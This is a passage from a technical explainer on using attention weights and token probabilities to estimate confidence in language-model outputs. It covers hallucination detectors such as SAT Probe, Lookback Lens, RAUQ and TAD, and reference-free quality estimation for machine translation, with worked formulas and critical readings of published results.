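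To increase the attention on a requirement, the method adds a bias of ln(ψ*/ψ) to its attention scores before the softmax, where ψ is the requirement's current share of the attention and ψ* is the target share. Tambon and colleagues used a target of 0.10, so a requirement with a share of 0.04 gets a bias of ln 2.5 = 0.92. After the softmax, its share is 0.10/1.06, or about 0.094. If p then rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29, which suggests that the test and the requirement belong together.

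The researchers used this measure to guide GPT-4.1 nano in writing extra tests for faulty programs. They compared it with guidance from ordinary code coverage, which marks the lines that no test has run.

| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

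The advantage is large, but attention may not account for all of it. The test writer worked from the faulty program when using code coverage, but from the requirements, with the uncovered ones marked, when using prompt coverage. Showing it the requirements without marking any might have produced much of the gain, but the experiment didn't test this. The attention measurements came from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Gemma 3 12B.

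## Attention signals inside large language models

Coverage scores compare attention with a target, such as 1.0 for each source word. There is no such target for answering a question. If someone asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, nobody can say in advance how much attention "Canada" should get while the model writes the name. Researchers have therefore looked for attention weights that change when a large language model makes a mistake.

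Researchers have two competing ideas about which attention patterns signal an error. One is that a model errs when it neglects the prompt. If it barely attends to "1920" when asked who was prime minister that year, it may name a famous prime minister from the wrong year. The other is that attention to the token the model has just generated drops when the model makes an error. An attention head's weights sum to one, so the same head can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a head moves from 0.6 on the preceding token and 0.4 on the prompt to 0.1 and 0.9. This change is reassuring under the first idea but a warning under the second.

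### Attention to the question

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In the tenant's question, "Canada" and "1920" are constraints. Their method, SAT Probe, uses the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to each constraint, before the model has written any of its answer. If a constraint has several tokens, as a person's name often does, the method takes the largest weight. It collects one such weight from every head in every layer, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability:

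P(constraint satisfied) = σ(w · A + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here A is the list of attention weights. The researchers fitted w and b on answers already marked right or wrong. For a question with two constraints, the method multiplies the two probabilities. If "Canada" gets 0.9 and "1920" gets 0.4, the answer gets 0.36, and the user can see that the year is more likely to be wrong, which a sequence probability would not show.

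The tests covered more than 40,000 prompts and three Llama 2 models. These are some AUROCs for the largest, with 70 billion parameters.

| Question about | Sequence probability | SAT Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basketball player's year of birth | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The performer of a song | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The director of a film | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| An organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
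| A person's citizenship | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| A person's mother tongue | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither signal wins everywhere. Combining them usually matches or improves on the better one, but for citizenship the combination did worse than attention alone.

SAT Probe may partly be detecting how popular a person is. Models answer more accurately about popular people, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from the attention weights, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. They measured popularity by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page. Popularity does not fully explain the probe's performance, because popularity alone had an AUROC of 0.74 on the birth-year questions, compared with 0.81 for the probe.

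The method also requires someone to mark the constraints in each question, though the researchers already knew them for their datasets. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a single probe trained on all seven kinds of one-constraint question worked almost as well as a separate probe for each kind. On the largest model, the single probe was clearly worse for some kinds, falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs.

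### Attention to a supplied text

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains everything it needs, for example by adding an invented detail to a summary. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how much a model looks back at the supplied text compared with its own output. For each head and each new token, they compute

LR = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

where A_context is the average attention weight per prompt token and A_new the average weight per token of the answer so far.

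Because these are averages, not totals, the ratio depends on length. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.4 to the first 10 tokens of the answer. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the lookback ratio is 0.13. With the same split after 40 tokens of answer, A_new falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 0.375. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the answer has just begun. At the first token, there is no earlier answer to average over, so *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models, sets A_new to zero, which makes the ratio 1.

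The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the resulting 1,024 numbers into a logistic regression, which predicts whether the stretch contains a hallucination. To train it, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the hallucinated passages. Its marks agreed with human judgments 97 percent of the time in a check on 70 summaries.

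These are the AUROCs when the training data came from the same task and when they came from the other one.

| Tested on | Unit of text | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Marked passages | 0.912 | 0.820 |
| Summaries | Marked passages | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Answers | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.871 | 0.660 |
| Summaries | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.853 | 0.661 |

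The last two rows are more realistic because they use fixed windows. A marked passage is either entirely sound or entirely hallucinated, but a user doesn't know where the hallucinations begin and end. With fixed windows, changing the task removed more than half of the detector's advantage over chance. Classifiers trained on hidden states scored about 0.95 to 0.97 on windows from their own task, better than Lookback Lens, but below 0.60 on the other task.

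Chuang and colleagues also used the detector while the model was writing. At each step, the model produced eight candidate continuations, and they kept the one the detector rated least likely to contain a hallucination. On 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, this reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414. The detector had been trained on summaries from a different news dataset, so it transferred to new articles within the same task.

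### A drop in attention to the preceding token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (ICML 2026), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, "What is King Henry holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII?" The model's answer included a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most attention heads gave little weight to the preceding token throughout the answer. One head gave it fairly high weight at most steps, but that weight dropped sharply when the model wrote "falcon". In another example, the model invented a 10-month sentence when summarizing an article about a benefit-fraud trial.

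The paper proposes that the preceding token normally helps determine the next one. When a model hallucinates, under this explanation, it relies more on what usually follows in texts on the topic, so its attention moves away from the immediate context. The paper's measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

The researchers then compared good and bad answers to TruthfulQA questions. They classified the answers with AlignScore, a model that scores how well one text supports another, counting scores above 0.9 as good and below 0.1 as bad. Attention heads with high average attention to the preceding token attended to it clearly more in good answers. Averaging over all heads in a layer mostly hid this difference. The researchers also measured attention to tokens up to six positions back. They found a substantial difference only for the two nearest tokens, and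 it was larger for the nearest one.

This evidence has several limits. Leaving out every answer between 0.1 and 0.9 makes the contrast look clearer than it would in practice. The "falcon" example compares a wrong noun with the words around it, but attention to the preceding token may differ between nouns and grammatical words even when both are right. The pictures for Llama come from layers 23 to 30, while the final method uses layers 10 to 22. When the researchers ran the method on layer 30 alone, its mean PRR over six datasets was 0.320, compared with 0.380 for the middle layers.

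### RAUQ step by step

RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) estimates a model's uncertainty from one answer, using the token probabilities and attention weights the model has already computed.

It first chooses a head in each layer. Let aᵢ be the weight that a head gives to the preceding token while the model generates token i. For an answer of N tokens, RAUQ computes

ā = (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_N) / (N − 1)

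for every head and keeps the one with the highest average. If one head has weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in a three-token answer and another has 0.2 and 0.2, their averages are 0.35 and 0.20, so RAUQ keeps the first. The choice is fairly stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the head that RAUQ chose most often was the same for translation and for conversational questions in 11 of the 13 middle layers.

The next step gives each token a confidence c that depends on the one before it:

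c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α · pᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability and α is its weight, which Vazhentsev and colleagues set to 0.2 for models without chat training. The recurrence is meant to account for early mistakes. After writing a wrong name, a model may assign very high probability to the words that follow because they fit the name. Multiplying by cᵢ₋₁ carries some of the earlier uncertainty forward.

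Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The chosen head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.6 at the second token and 0.1 at the third. Then

c₂ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.592

c₃ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.592 = 0.207

If the attention had stayed at 0.6, c₃ would have been 0.444.

RAUQ then averages the logarithms of the confidences and changes the sign, which gives an uncertainty score for the layer:

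u = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln cᵢ

The result is (0.105 + 0.524 + 1.573) / 3 ≈ 0.73 with the drop in attention and 0.48 without it. The same average over the token probabilities alone would be 0.18 in both cases. Taking logarithms lets one very low confidence raise the score a lot, which is useful if the error is in a single name or date.

Finally, RAUQ repeats the calculation for each layer in the middle third of the model and takes the highest score. If the chosen head in another layer had weights of 0.7 and 0.5, that layer's score would be 0.46 and the answer would still get 0.73, so one high-scoring layer is enough to raise the final score. In the tests, the maximum and the median over layers worked about equally well, with mean PRRs of 0.413 and 0.412.

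RAUQ scores for short and long answers are not directly comparable, even though RAUQ averages over length. A one-token answer has no preceding answer token, so its score depends only on the token's probability. In a long answer, even if every token had a probability of 1 and attention to the preceding token stayed at 0.6, the confidences would settle at 0.2 / (1 − 0.48) = 0.385, or an uncertainty of about 0.96. A threshold set on paragraphs would therefore be too lenient for one-word answers.

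Software can also shift the scale. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq*, from the open library LM-Polygraph, adds 1 to every score, so the worked example comes out as 1.73. The ranking stays the same, but a threshold calculated from the published formula would be wrong for these scores. The library's default settings are for models without chat training, so users have to change them for a chatbot.

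### How much the attention adds

RAUQ combines attention with token probabilities, so its results don't show how much attention contributes by itself. An older method, the Attention Score (Sriramanan et al., 2024), uses attention alone. Each position in a decoder-only model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a head's attention weights form a triangular matrix, whose determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. As the RAUQ paper describes it, the Attention Score is the logarithm of this determinant, divided by length. Each diagonal entry is a position's attention to itself. During generation, this is also the weight on the preceding token, because the query that produces a new token comes from the position before it.

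The original version of the score averages over the prompt tokens as well as the answer tokens, so it mostly reflects the prompt when the prompt is much longer than the answer. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has three. If one answer token's attention weight falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its logarithm falls by 1.79, but the average over all 203 tokens falls by only 0.009.

Vazhentsev and colleagues changed one component at a time on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the mean PRR over twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They computed PRR only up to a 50% rejection rate, so these figures aren't comparable with PRRs computed over the whole curve.

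| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score, prompt and answer | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer only, selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ's recurrence without attention | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ without the recurrence | 0.388 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Dropping the prompt raised the Attention Score by 0.032, and selecting heads raised it by another 0.043. Even then, attention alone was a poor guide to quality. Most of RAUQ's performance comes from the token probabilities, since perplexity alone reaches 0.370. But without attention, the recurrence carries 80 percent of each token's confidence to the next regardless of how strongly the two tokens are linked, and the result is worse than perplexity.

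The level of attention seems to be at least as informative a warning sign as a sudden drop like the one at "falcon". Replacing the attention weight with its difference from the head's recent average, or with its ratio to the running average, lowered the mean PRR to between 0.289 and 0.366. The comparison is less clear than these averages suggest, because much of the gap comes from CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarise. Without it, the best of these variants averages 0.39 and RAUQ 0.41.

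RAUQ's PRR on CNN/DailyMail is also unstable. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in two other comparisons in the same paper. At least the comparison that gave 0.157 used the same weight of 0.2 on probability as the main results. Small differences on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The signal may not be specific to attention weights. The researchers replaced the weights with scores from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the network influences the output. The mean PRR over seven datasets fell only slightly, from 0.444 to 0.440.

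For chat models, the recommended version of RAUQ relies on attention much less. It replaces pᵢ with ln |V| − Hᵢ, where |V| is the vocabulary size and Hᵢ is the token entropy, and raises α to 0.9. If entropy is similar from token to token, attention contributes at most a tenth of each token's confidence. The gain over mean token entropy is correspondingly small, with a mean PRR of 0.379 compared with 0.365 across three tasks and two chat models.

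Using RAUQ requires no labels, but choosing α did. The researchers chose 0.2 based on a small set of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, using datasets outside the test, and kept that value for every other model without chat training.

### Summaries and running time

Summaries are hard for methods that look for a single wrong token, because errors can be spread over many words. These are the mean PRRs on three summarisation datasets. AlignScore measured how well the original document supported each summary, so an accurate summary that left out the main point could still score highly.

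| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.428 | 0.213 | 0.392 | 0.181 |
| Perplexity | 0.419 | 0.254 | 0.375 | 0.180 |
| Sequence probability | 0.296 | 0.151 | 0.334 | 0.177 |
| Attention Score | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.126 | 0.133 |

RAUQ clearly beats semantic entropy, but its performance is hard to distinguish from perplexity's. It beats perplexity by at most 0.017 and trails it by 0.041 on Qwen. These gaps are small compared with the instability on CNN/DailyMail, one of the three datasets. RAUQ's advantage over other scores is larger in translation.

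RAUQ did less well on other models. On summaries from the two smallest, SmolLM2 360M and Llama 3.2 1B, its PRRs were 0.356 and 0.423, lower than sequence probability's 0.449 and 0.507. It tied with perplexity on Llama 3.1 70B. On the chat models GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Attention Score came first with 0.321 and 0.230, and RAUQ, with 0.196 and 0.150, scored below sequence probability. Most of the Attention Score's terms come from the article in the prompt, so it may reflect how hard the article is to summarise. RAUQ had the best summarisation result outright on only two of the nine models, so the paper's statement that it consistently outperforms other methods is too strong for this task.

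The evidence that RAUQ adds little computing time is much stronger. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Llama 3.1 8B took an average of 1.16 seconds to produce an output without RAUQ and 1.17 seconds with it. The researchers put the overhead at 0.3 percent. Semantic entropy and SAR, which both use repeated answers, took 6.40 and 10.71 seconds, respectively.

### Attention as a weight on token probabilities

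Attention can also help to decide which token probabilities matter. Length-normalised probability gives every token equal weight, which is why the answer with one doubtful year among nine easy tokens still scored 0.84. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, replace the equal weights with attention weights:

CSL = Σᵢ wᵢ · ln pᵢ, with wᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

If the year gets half of the attention and the other nine tokens share the rest, the score is −0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.84.

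The weights come from a second prompt that, like P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct. The method uses only the attention from the last token of this prompt to each token of the answer, and ignores the model's verdict. In one example, the answer was that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. The date received more attention for a "when" question than for a "who" or "what" question.

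Most attention heads are of little use for estimating confidence. Lin and colleagues scored every head on 1,000 graded questions and kept the ten whose weights best separated right from wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs on Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset, and its last column uses heads chosen on CoQA.

| Model | Equal weights | CSL | CSL, heads chosen on CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
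| Llama 2 13B | 0.695 | 0.737 | 0.709 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.711 | 0.767 | 0.727 |

CSL helped on all three models, but the gain was smaller when the attention heads were chosen using another dataset. For Mistral, the gain fell from 0.056 to 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.033 across repeated splits of the data. On CoQA itself, CSL outperformed equal weights by only about 0.01.

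The model's verdict on its own answers, P(True), was much less useful than its attention, with an AUROC of only 0.548 for Mistral on these queries. The model could apparently locate the important words without being able to judge whether they were correct. CSL still depends on the probabilities of those words, so it can't detect a wrong year that the model gave a probability of 0.97.

Focus, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, similarly selects important words, using word rarity and a tool that recognises names. It also raises a token's uncertainty when the token attends to earlier tokens about which the model was unsure, so it treats a confident statement about a doubtful name as less certain. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared Focus with a simplified version that keeps only the attention and the token probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean PRR over the twelve datasets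 was 0.331 for Focus and 0.345 for the simplified version, so the other components didn't help there. Both scored below perplexity. On Gemma 2 9B, Focus scored slightly higher than perplexity, at 0.392 against 0.385.

### Learning how doubt carries forward

Focus and RAUQ use fixed rules to carry uncertainty from one token to the next. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, instead learn the rule from graded outputs. In their example, Gemma 7B gave a wrong answer whose first token, "Spanish", had a low probability. The later tokens had high probabilities because they followed naturally from the first, so most of the answer looked reliable.

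Their method, trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), estimates the chance qᵢ that a token is correct without assuming that the preceding token was:

qᵢ = pᵢ · qᵢ₋₁ + Gᵢ · (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

The model's own probability pᵢ stands for the chance that the token is right if the preceding one was right. Gᵢ is the chance that it is right if the preceding one was wrong. If the preceding token's chance of being right is qᵢ₋₁ = 0.3, with pᵢ = 0.95 and Gᵢ = 0.1, the current token's estimated chance of being right is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355, far below the model's 0.95.

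The model doesn't supply Gᵢ, so a regression predicts it from every head's attention between the current and preceding tokens, together with pᵢ and qᵢ₋₁. The 2025 version of *Unconditional Truthfulness* trains the regression in two stages so that it can use its own scores for earlier tokens as inputs. The 2024 version gets its training targets by checking whether each generated token appears in the reference answer. This test is crude because even a completely wrong answer can share words like "the" with the reference. A second set of targets therefore also reflects how similar the whole answer is to the reference.

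TAD considers only the preceding token because that token received the most attention in 76 percent of cases when Gemma 7B answered TruthfulQA questions. But the doubtful word may be further back. In "Mackenzie King was a Liberal", the error about who held office is in the name, several tokens before the end. TAD's recurrence can carry uncertainty from each token to the next, but the uncertainty may weaken over several tokens.

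Training on graded outputs works well when the test material resembles the training data. The RAUQ paper compared the methods on ten datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, training those that needed it either on the same dataset they were tested on or on the other nine.

| Method | Mean PRR, trained on the same dataset | Mean PRR, trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.495 | 0.166 |
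| RAUQ, no training | 0.432 | 0.432 |

Both trained methods lost more than half of their PRR on unfamiliar datasets, and a change of task was not the only cause. When the researchers held out XSum, the PRR of Lookback Lens fell from 0.528 to 0.171, even though the training data still contained two other summarisation datasets. When they held out German-to-English translation, no translation data remained, and its PRR fell from 0.613 to −0.018, slightly worse than random rejection.

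TAD or Lookback Lens is therefore a better choice than RAUQ for a user with graded examples of the exact task, but RAUQ is safer without them. TAD, which uses attention to the preceding token, beat Lookback Lens in both settings, but this doesn't show that its attention signal is better, because TAD also used token probabilities and Lookback Lens did not. A fairer test would train the same classifier twice, once on each kind of attention weight.

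## Ranking machine translations without a reference

People want to rank translations for at least three reasons. The tenant might paste the German sentence into three translation tools and want to know which English version to trust. A company with 10,000 machine-translated product descriptions might want to find the 500 worst and pay a translator to fix them. A buyer might want to know which of two translation systems is better overall. A score that works well for one of these tasks can fail at another.

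### Why the three tasks come apart

Suppose systems A and B each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. People rate the four translations out of 100, and we also score them with two hypothetical metrics.

| Translation | Human rating | Difficulty score | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, system A | 90 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Easy sentence, system B | 80 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hard sentence, system A | 50 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
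| Hard sentence, system B | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The difficulty score depends only on the German sentence, so A and B always tie and the score is useless to the tenant and the buyer. It would work well for the company, because the hard sentence has the worst translations. The comparison score is higher for the better translation of each sentence, and A has the higher average (0.6 against 0.5), but the company would pay to fix the easy sentence if it used this score.

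Sequence probability falls as a translation gets longer. This distorts a ranking more when it compares translations of a long sentence and a short one than when it compares different translations of the same sentence.

Comparing systems is easier than comparing individual translations in one respect, because random errors average out. Suppose system A's translations are 2 points better than system B's, and each translation's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On one sentence, A's translation would score higher about 53 percent of the time. Over 1,000 sentences, A's average score would be higher about 99 percent of the time. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. If B's translations get 3 extra points for their style, adding more sentences makes it more likely that B will wrongly rank first.

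### The 2017 attention score

Rikters and Fishel tested their score, the sum of a coverage term and two entropy terms, on ranking translations without a reference. Two systems, Nematus and Neural Monkey, each translated 200 sentences from English to Latvian and 200 from Latvian to English. Native Latvian speakers rated the two translations of each sentence side by side.

Excluding pairs that people rated equally, the Kendall correlation τ between the score's rankings and people's was 0.086 into Latvian and −0.153 into English. The share of agreements is (1 + τ)/2, so the score agreed with people on 54 percent of pairs into Latvian and 42 percent into English. With at most 200 pairs, ranking at random would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.086 at least one time in five. Rikters and Fishel call the correlation weak in their abstract but good in their conclusion, a description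 these results don't support.

Rikters and Fishel then used the score to filter training data. Developers often get more data for a Latvian-to-English system by machine-translating English text into Latvian, which is known as back-translation, but the Latvian may be wrong. Rikters and Fishel scored millions of such translations, kept the higher-scoring half and trained new systems on it. For comparison, they also filtered by perplexity under a small language model. These are the BLEU scores on the test sets.

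| Training data | English to Latvian | Latvian to English | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-translations | 11.90 | 12.40 | 20.11 | 26.26 |
| All back-translations | 13.50 | 13.81 | 22.68 | 29.35 |
| Better half by perplexity | 13.52 | 14.30 | 23.48 | 29.42 |
| Better half by attention | 12.76 | 14.83 | 23.16 | 29.47 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.22 BLEU is for Latvian to English on 200 development sentences. On the full test set, the gain over using all the data was 1.02. Filtering by attention also helped slightly in both German directions, but it lowered BLEU by 0.74 for translation into Latvian.

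Rikters and Fishel suggest that filtering worked best for Latvian to English because their score had agreed more with people in that direction. When they used it to pick the better half of the 200 rated sentences, 60 percent of its choices matched people's, compared with 52 percent for English to Latvian. However, back-translated data for a Latvian-to-English system consists of English-to-Latvian translations, so the relevant figure is probably 52 percent, which is close to chance.

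In the last experiment, the score chose between the two systems' translations of each of 200 sentences.

| BLEU | English to Latvian | Latvian to English | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Monkey alone | 13.74 | 11.09 | 18.89 | 26.07 |
| Nematus alone | 13.80 | 12.64 | 22.35 | 30.53 |
| Attention score's choice | 14.79 | 12.65 | 20.19 | 27.06 |
| People's choice | 15.12 | 13.24 | 23.86 | 34.26 |

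The gain of 0.99 is for English to Latvian, where the systems were almost equally good. For the German directions, choosing translations by the score gave results 2.16 and 3.47 BLEU worse than using Nematus for every sentence. Choosing a system at random for each sentence would give a BLEU roughly halfway between the systems, at about 20.6 and 28.3, so the score did worse than chance there. Rikters and Fishel's explanation is that a badly trained system can be more confident in a bad translation than a good system is in a decent one.

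Even the successful case looks weaker by human judgment. Choosing by the score matched people's choices on 62.5 percent of the English-to-Latvian sentences, but always choosing Neural Monkey would have matched them on 61.5 percent.

### How a weak score can still help

A filter can be useful even if its scores have a correlation with quality near zero, as long as it removes the worst translations. Suppose 5 percent of a set of back-translations are unrelated to their source, and a score puts 90 percent of these in its lower half but orders everything else at random. Keeping only the upper half reduces the share of unrelated translations from 5 percent to 1 percent, which could considerably help a system trained on them. Yet the Kendall correlation with quality over all pairs of sentences is only about 0.04, because the score can't detect a difference in quality within nine out of ten pairs.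 The filter also discards about half of the sound translations, so it is only worth using when there is plenty of data.

A score can also be used to choose between two systems' translations of each sentence. If the systems are equally good overall but fail on different sentences, choosing at random does not lower average quality, and choosing even slightly better than random raises it. If one system is 4 BLEU better, switching to the other at random lowers quality on average, so the score has to be right often enough to make up for the difference.

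### Human ratings for six language pairs

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined the company's task of sorting one system's output in a larger study. Professional translators rated machine translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100. The test sets contained 1,000 sentences for each of six language pairs, ranging from Sinhala–English, which had little training data, to English–German, which had a lot.

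By then, transformers, which have multiple attention heads in each layer, had replaced networks with a single set of attention weights. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore computed attention entropy for every head in every layer and averaged the results. They also tried taking the minimum and looked for the single best head.

Another of their scores uses Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any one part. In Monte Carlo dropout it stays on while the model scores a finished translation, and the model scores the translation N times with different parts missing. The result is the average token logprob over all the passes:

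D-TP = (1/N) · Σₙ (1/T) · Σₜ ln pₙ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here pₙ is the probability in pass n and T is the number of tokens. For example, two translations might both have an average logprob of −0.45 in the full network. If three dropout passes give the first −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, its D-TP is −0.5. If they give the second −0.8, −0.9 and −1.6, its D-TP is −1.1, so its high probability depended on the full network. Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 passes, although using more than ten improved the results very little.

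The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The signs for attention entropy are reversed so that higher is better throughout. The trained estimator learned from 7,000 rated translations for each language pair.

| Language pair | Attention entropy, all heads | Attention entropy, best head | Average token logprob | Dropout average (D-TP) | Trained estimator |
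|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Nepali–English | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Estonian–English | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Romanian–English | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| English–German | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| English–Chinese | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Averaged attention entropy came last for every language pair. The best attention head did much better and beat the logprob for English–German, but finding it required human ratings. A user who has those ratings could train an estimator instead. The best-head figures may also be too high, since the highest of many correlations can be high partly by chance.

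Fomicheva and colleagues attribute attention's poor performance to good translations that don't match the source word for word, and to averaging over attention heads with different functions.

All the methods did poorly on English–German, largely because nearly all the translations were good. The middle half of the ratings spanned 12 points, from 80.7 to 92.7, while the raters differed from each other by 13.7 points on average. A score can hardly predict differences that the raters could not agree on. For Romanian–English, the middle half of the ratings spanned 42 points. Correlations measured on different language pairs are therefore weak evidence of which pair a score suits best, and the problem grows as translation improves.

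Dropout helped detect errors that the ordinary logprob missed. Two Estonian–English translations had almost the same average logprob, −0.50 and −0.48, but human ratings of 62 and 1. In another example, the source said that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika, and the system wrote "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." When the model translated the sentence again with dropout, the new versions included a silver bullet, a carpenter and a puzzle in a coffin. A good translation of a different sentence hardly changed with dropout. Measuring the similarity of these repeated translations worked better than D-TP for Sinhala and Nepali, but it takes more computation because the model has to generate new translations instead of only scoring an existing one.

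The same study also tested the variance of the logprob across dropout passes, which Shuo Wang and colleagues had found in 2019 to be one of the best ways to reduce the influence of bad back-translations in training. But it was a poor quality score, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.36, well below D-TP for every language pair.

A good correlation within one system's output also doesn't mean that the system is good. On 400 Estonian sentences, the logprob's correlation with the ratings was 0.538 for translations from an ensemble of four models and 0.533 for translations that a single model produced by random sampling. But the average rating was 61.2 for the ensemble and 42.0 for the single model. Training one model for longer made it more confident but left its translation quality about the same, which weakened the correlation.

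### Translations detached from their source

Attention is more useful for a narrower version of the company's task, finding translations that are detached from the source. Guerreiro and colleagues designed their 2022 detector to do this, and Onyshchuk and colleagues' version of it reached an AUROC of 0.946 for fully detached translations.

That is far better than anything attention entropy achieved on human ratings, and much of the gap comes from the difference in the task. Attention usually looks abnormal across the whole sentence when a decoder ignores the source, but it can look normal when the decoder mistranslates one word. Single-word errors like this cause most of the variation in human ratings, at least for a reasonably good system.

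A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because detached translations are rare. About one in ten of the translations in Onyshchuk and colleagues' comparison was a hallucination. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of detached translations and also flags 10 percent of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 translations were detached, it would flag 90 detached translations and 90 sound ones, so half of its warnings would be right. If only 10 were detached, it would flag 9 detached translations and 99 sound ones, so 92 percent of its warnings would be false. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. A company that pays someone to check each warning may accept that rate, but automatically deleting the flagged translations would remove mostly good ones.

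### RAUQ on translations

RAUQ combines token probabilities with the attention from one head in each layer to the preceding token. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on 2,000 French-to-English and 2,000 German-to-English sentences. The table gives the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over the two language pairs.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
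| RAUQ | 0.452 | 0.438 | 0.473 | 0.465 |
| Perplexity | 0.380 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.439 |
| Sequence probability | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.291 |
| Attention Score | 0.178 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.089 |

RAUQ scored highest on all four models, 0.03 to 0.07 above perplexity. Most of this lead came from German. On French, it ranged from 0.05 for Llama to zero for Qwen. When the researchers instead divided translations into good and bad and computed AUROC, the lead was smaller, with RAUQ scoring 0.71 to 0.73 and perplexity 0.69 to 0.72.

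Attention contributed little by itself. On Llama, attention to the preceding token in selected heads had a PRR of 0.19 for French and 0.20 for German. Carrying uncertainty from one token to the next mattered more to RAUQ. Without that step, its mean PRR on translation was 0.384, almost the same as perplexity's 0.380.

The results held up fairly well on other models. On Llama 3.1 70B, RAUQ scored 0.457, against 0.447 for sequence probability and 0.335 for perplexity. On chat models, RAUQ uses token entropy, so the proper comparison is with mean token entropy alone. RAUQ scored higher on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (0.505 against 0.478) and slightly lower on GPT-OSS 20B (0.525 against 0.532).

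The quality scores for these translations came from COMET, not from human graders. COMET is a trained model that predicts a human rating from the source, the translation and a reference. The PRR therefore measures how well RAUQ predicts COMET's scores, including any mistakes in them. The gaps between methods are small enough that a different grader might change their ranking.

The test also ranks translations of different sentences, which is the company's task. Any score could succeed partly by reflecting how difficult the source sentences are, as the difficulty score in the first table did. Testing whether RAUQ could help the tenant choose among three versions of one sentence would require several translations of each source, and these experiments used only one.

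### Trained estimators and language model judges

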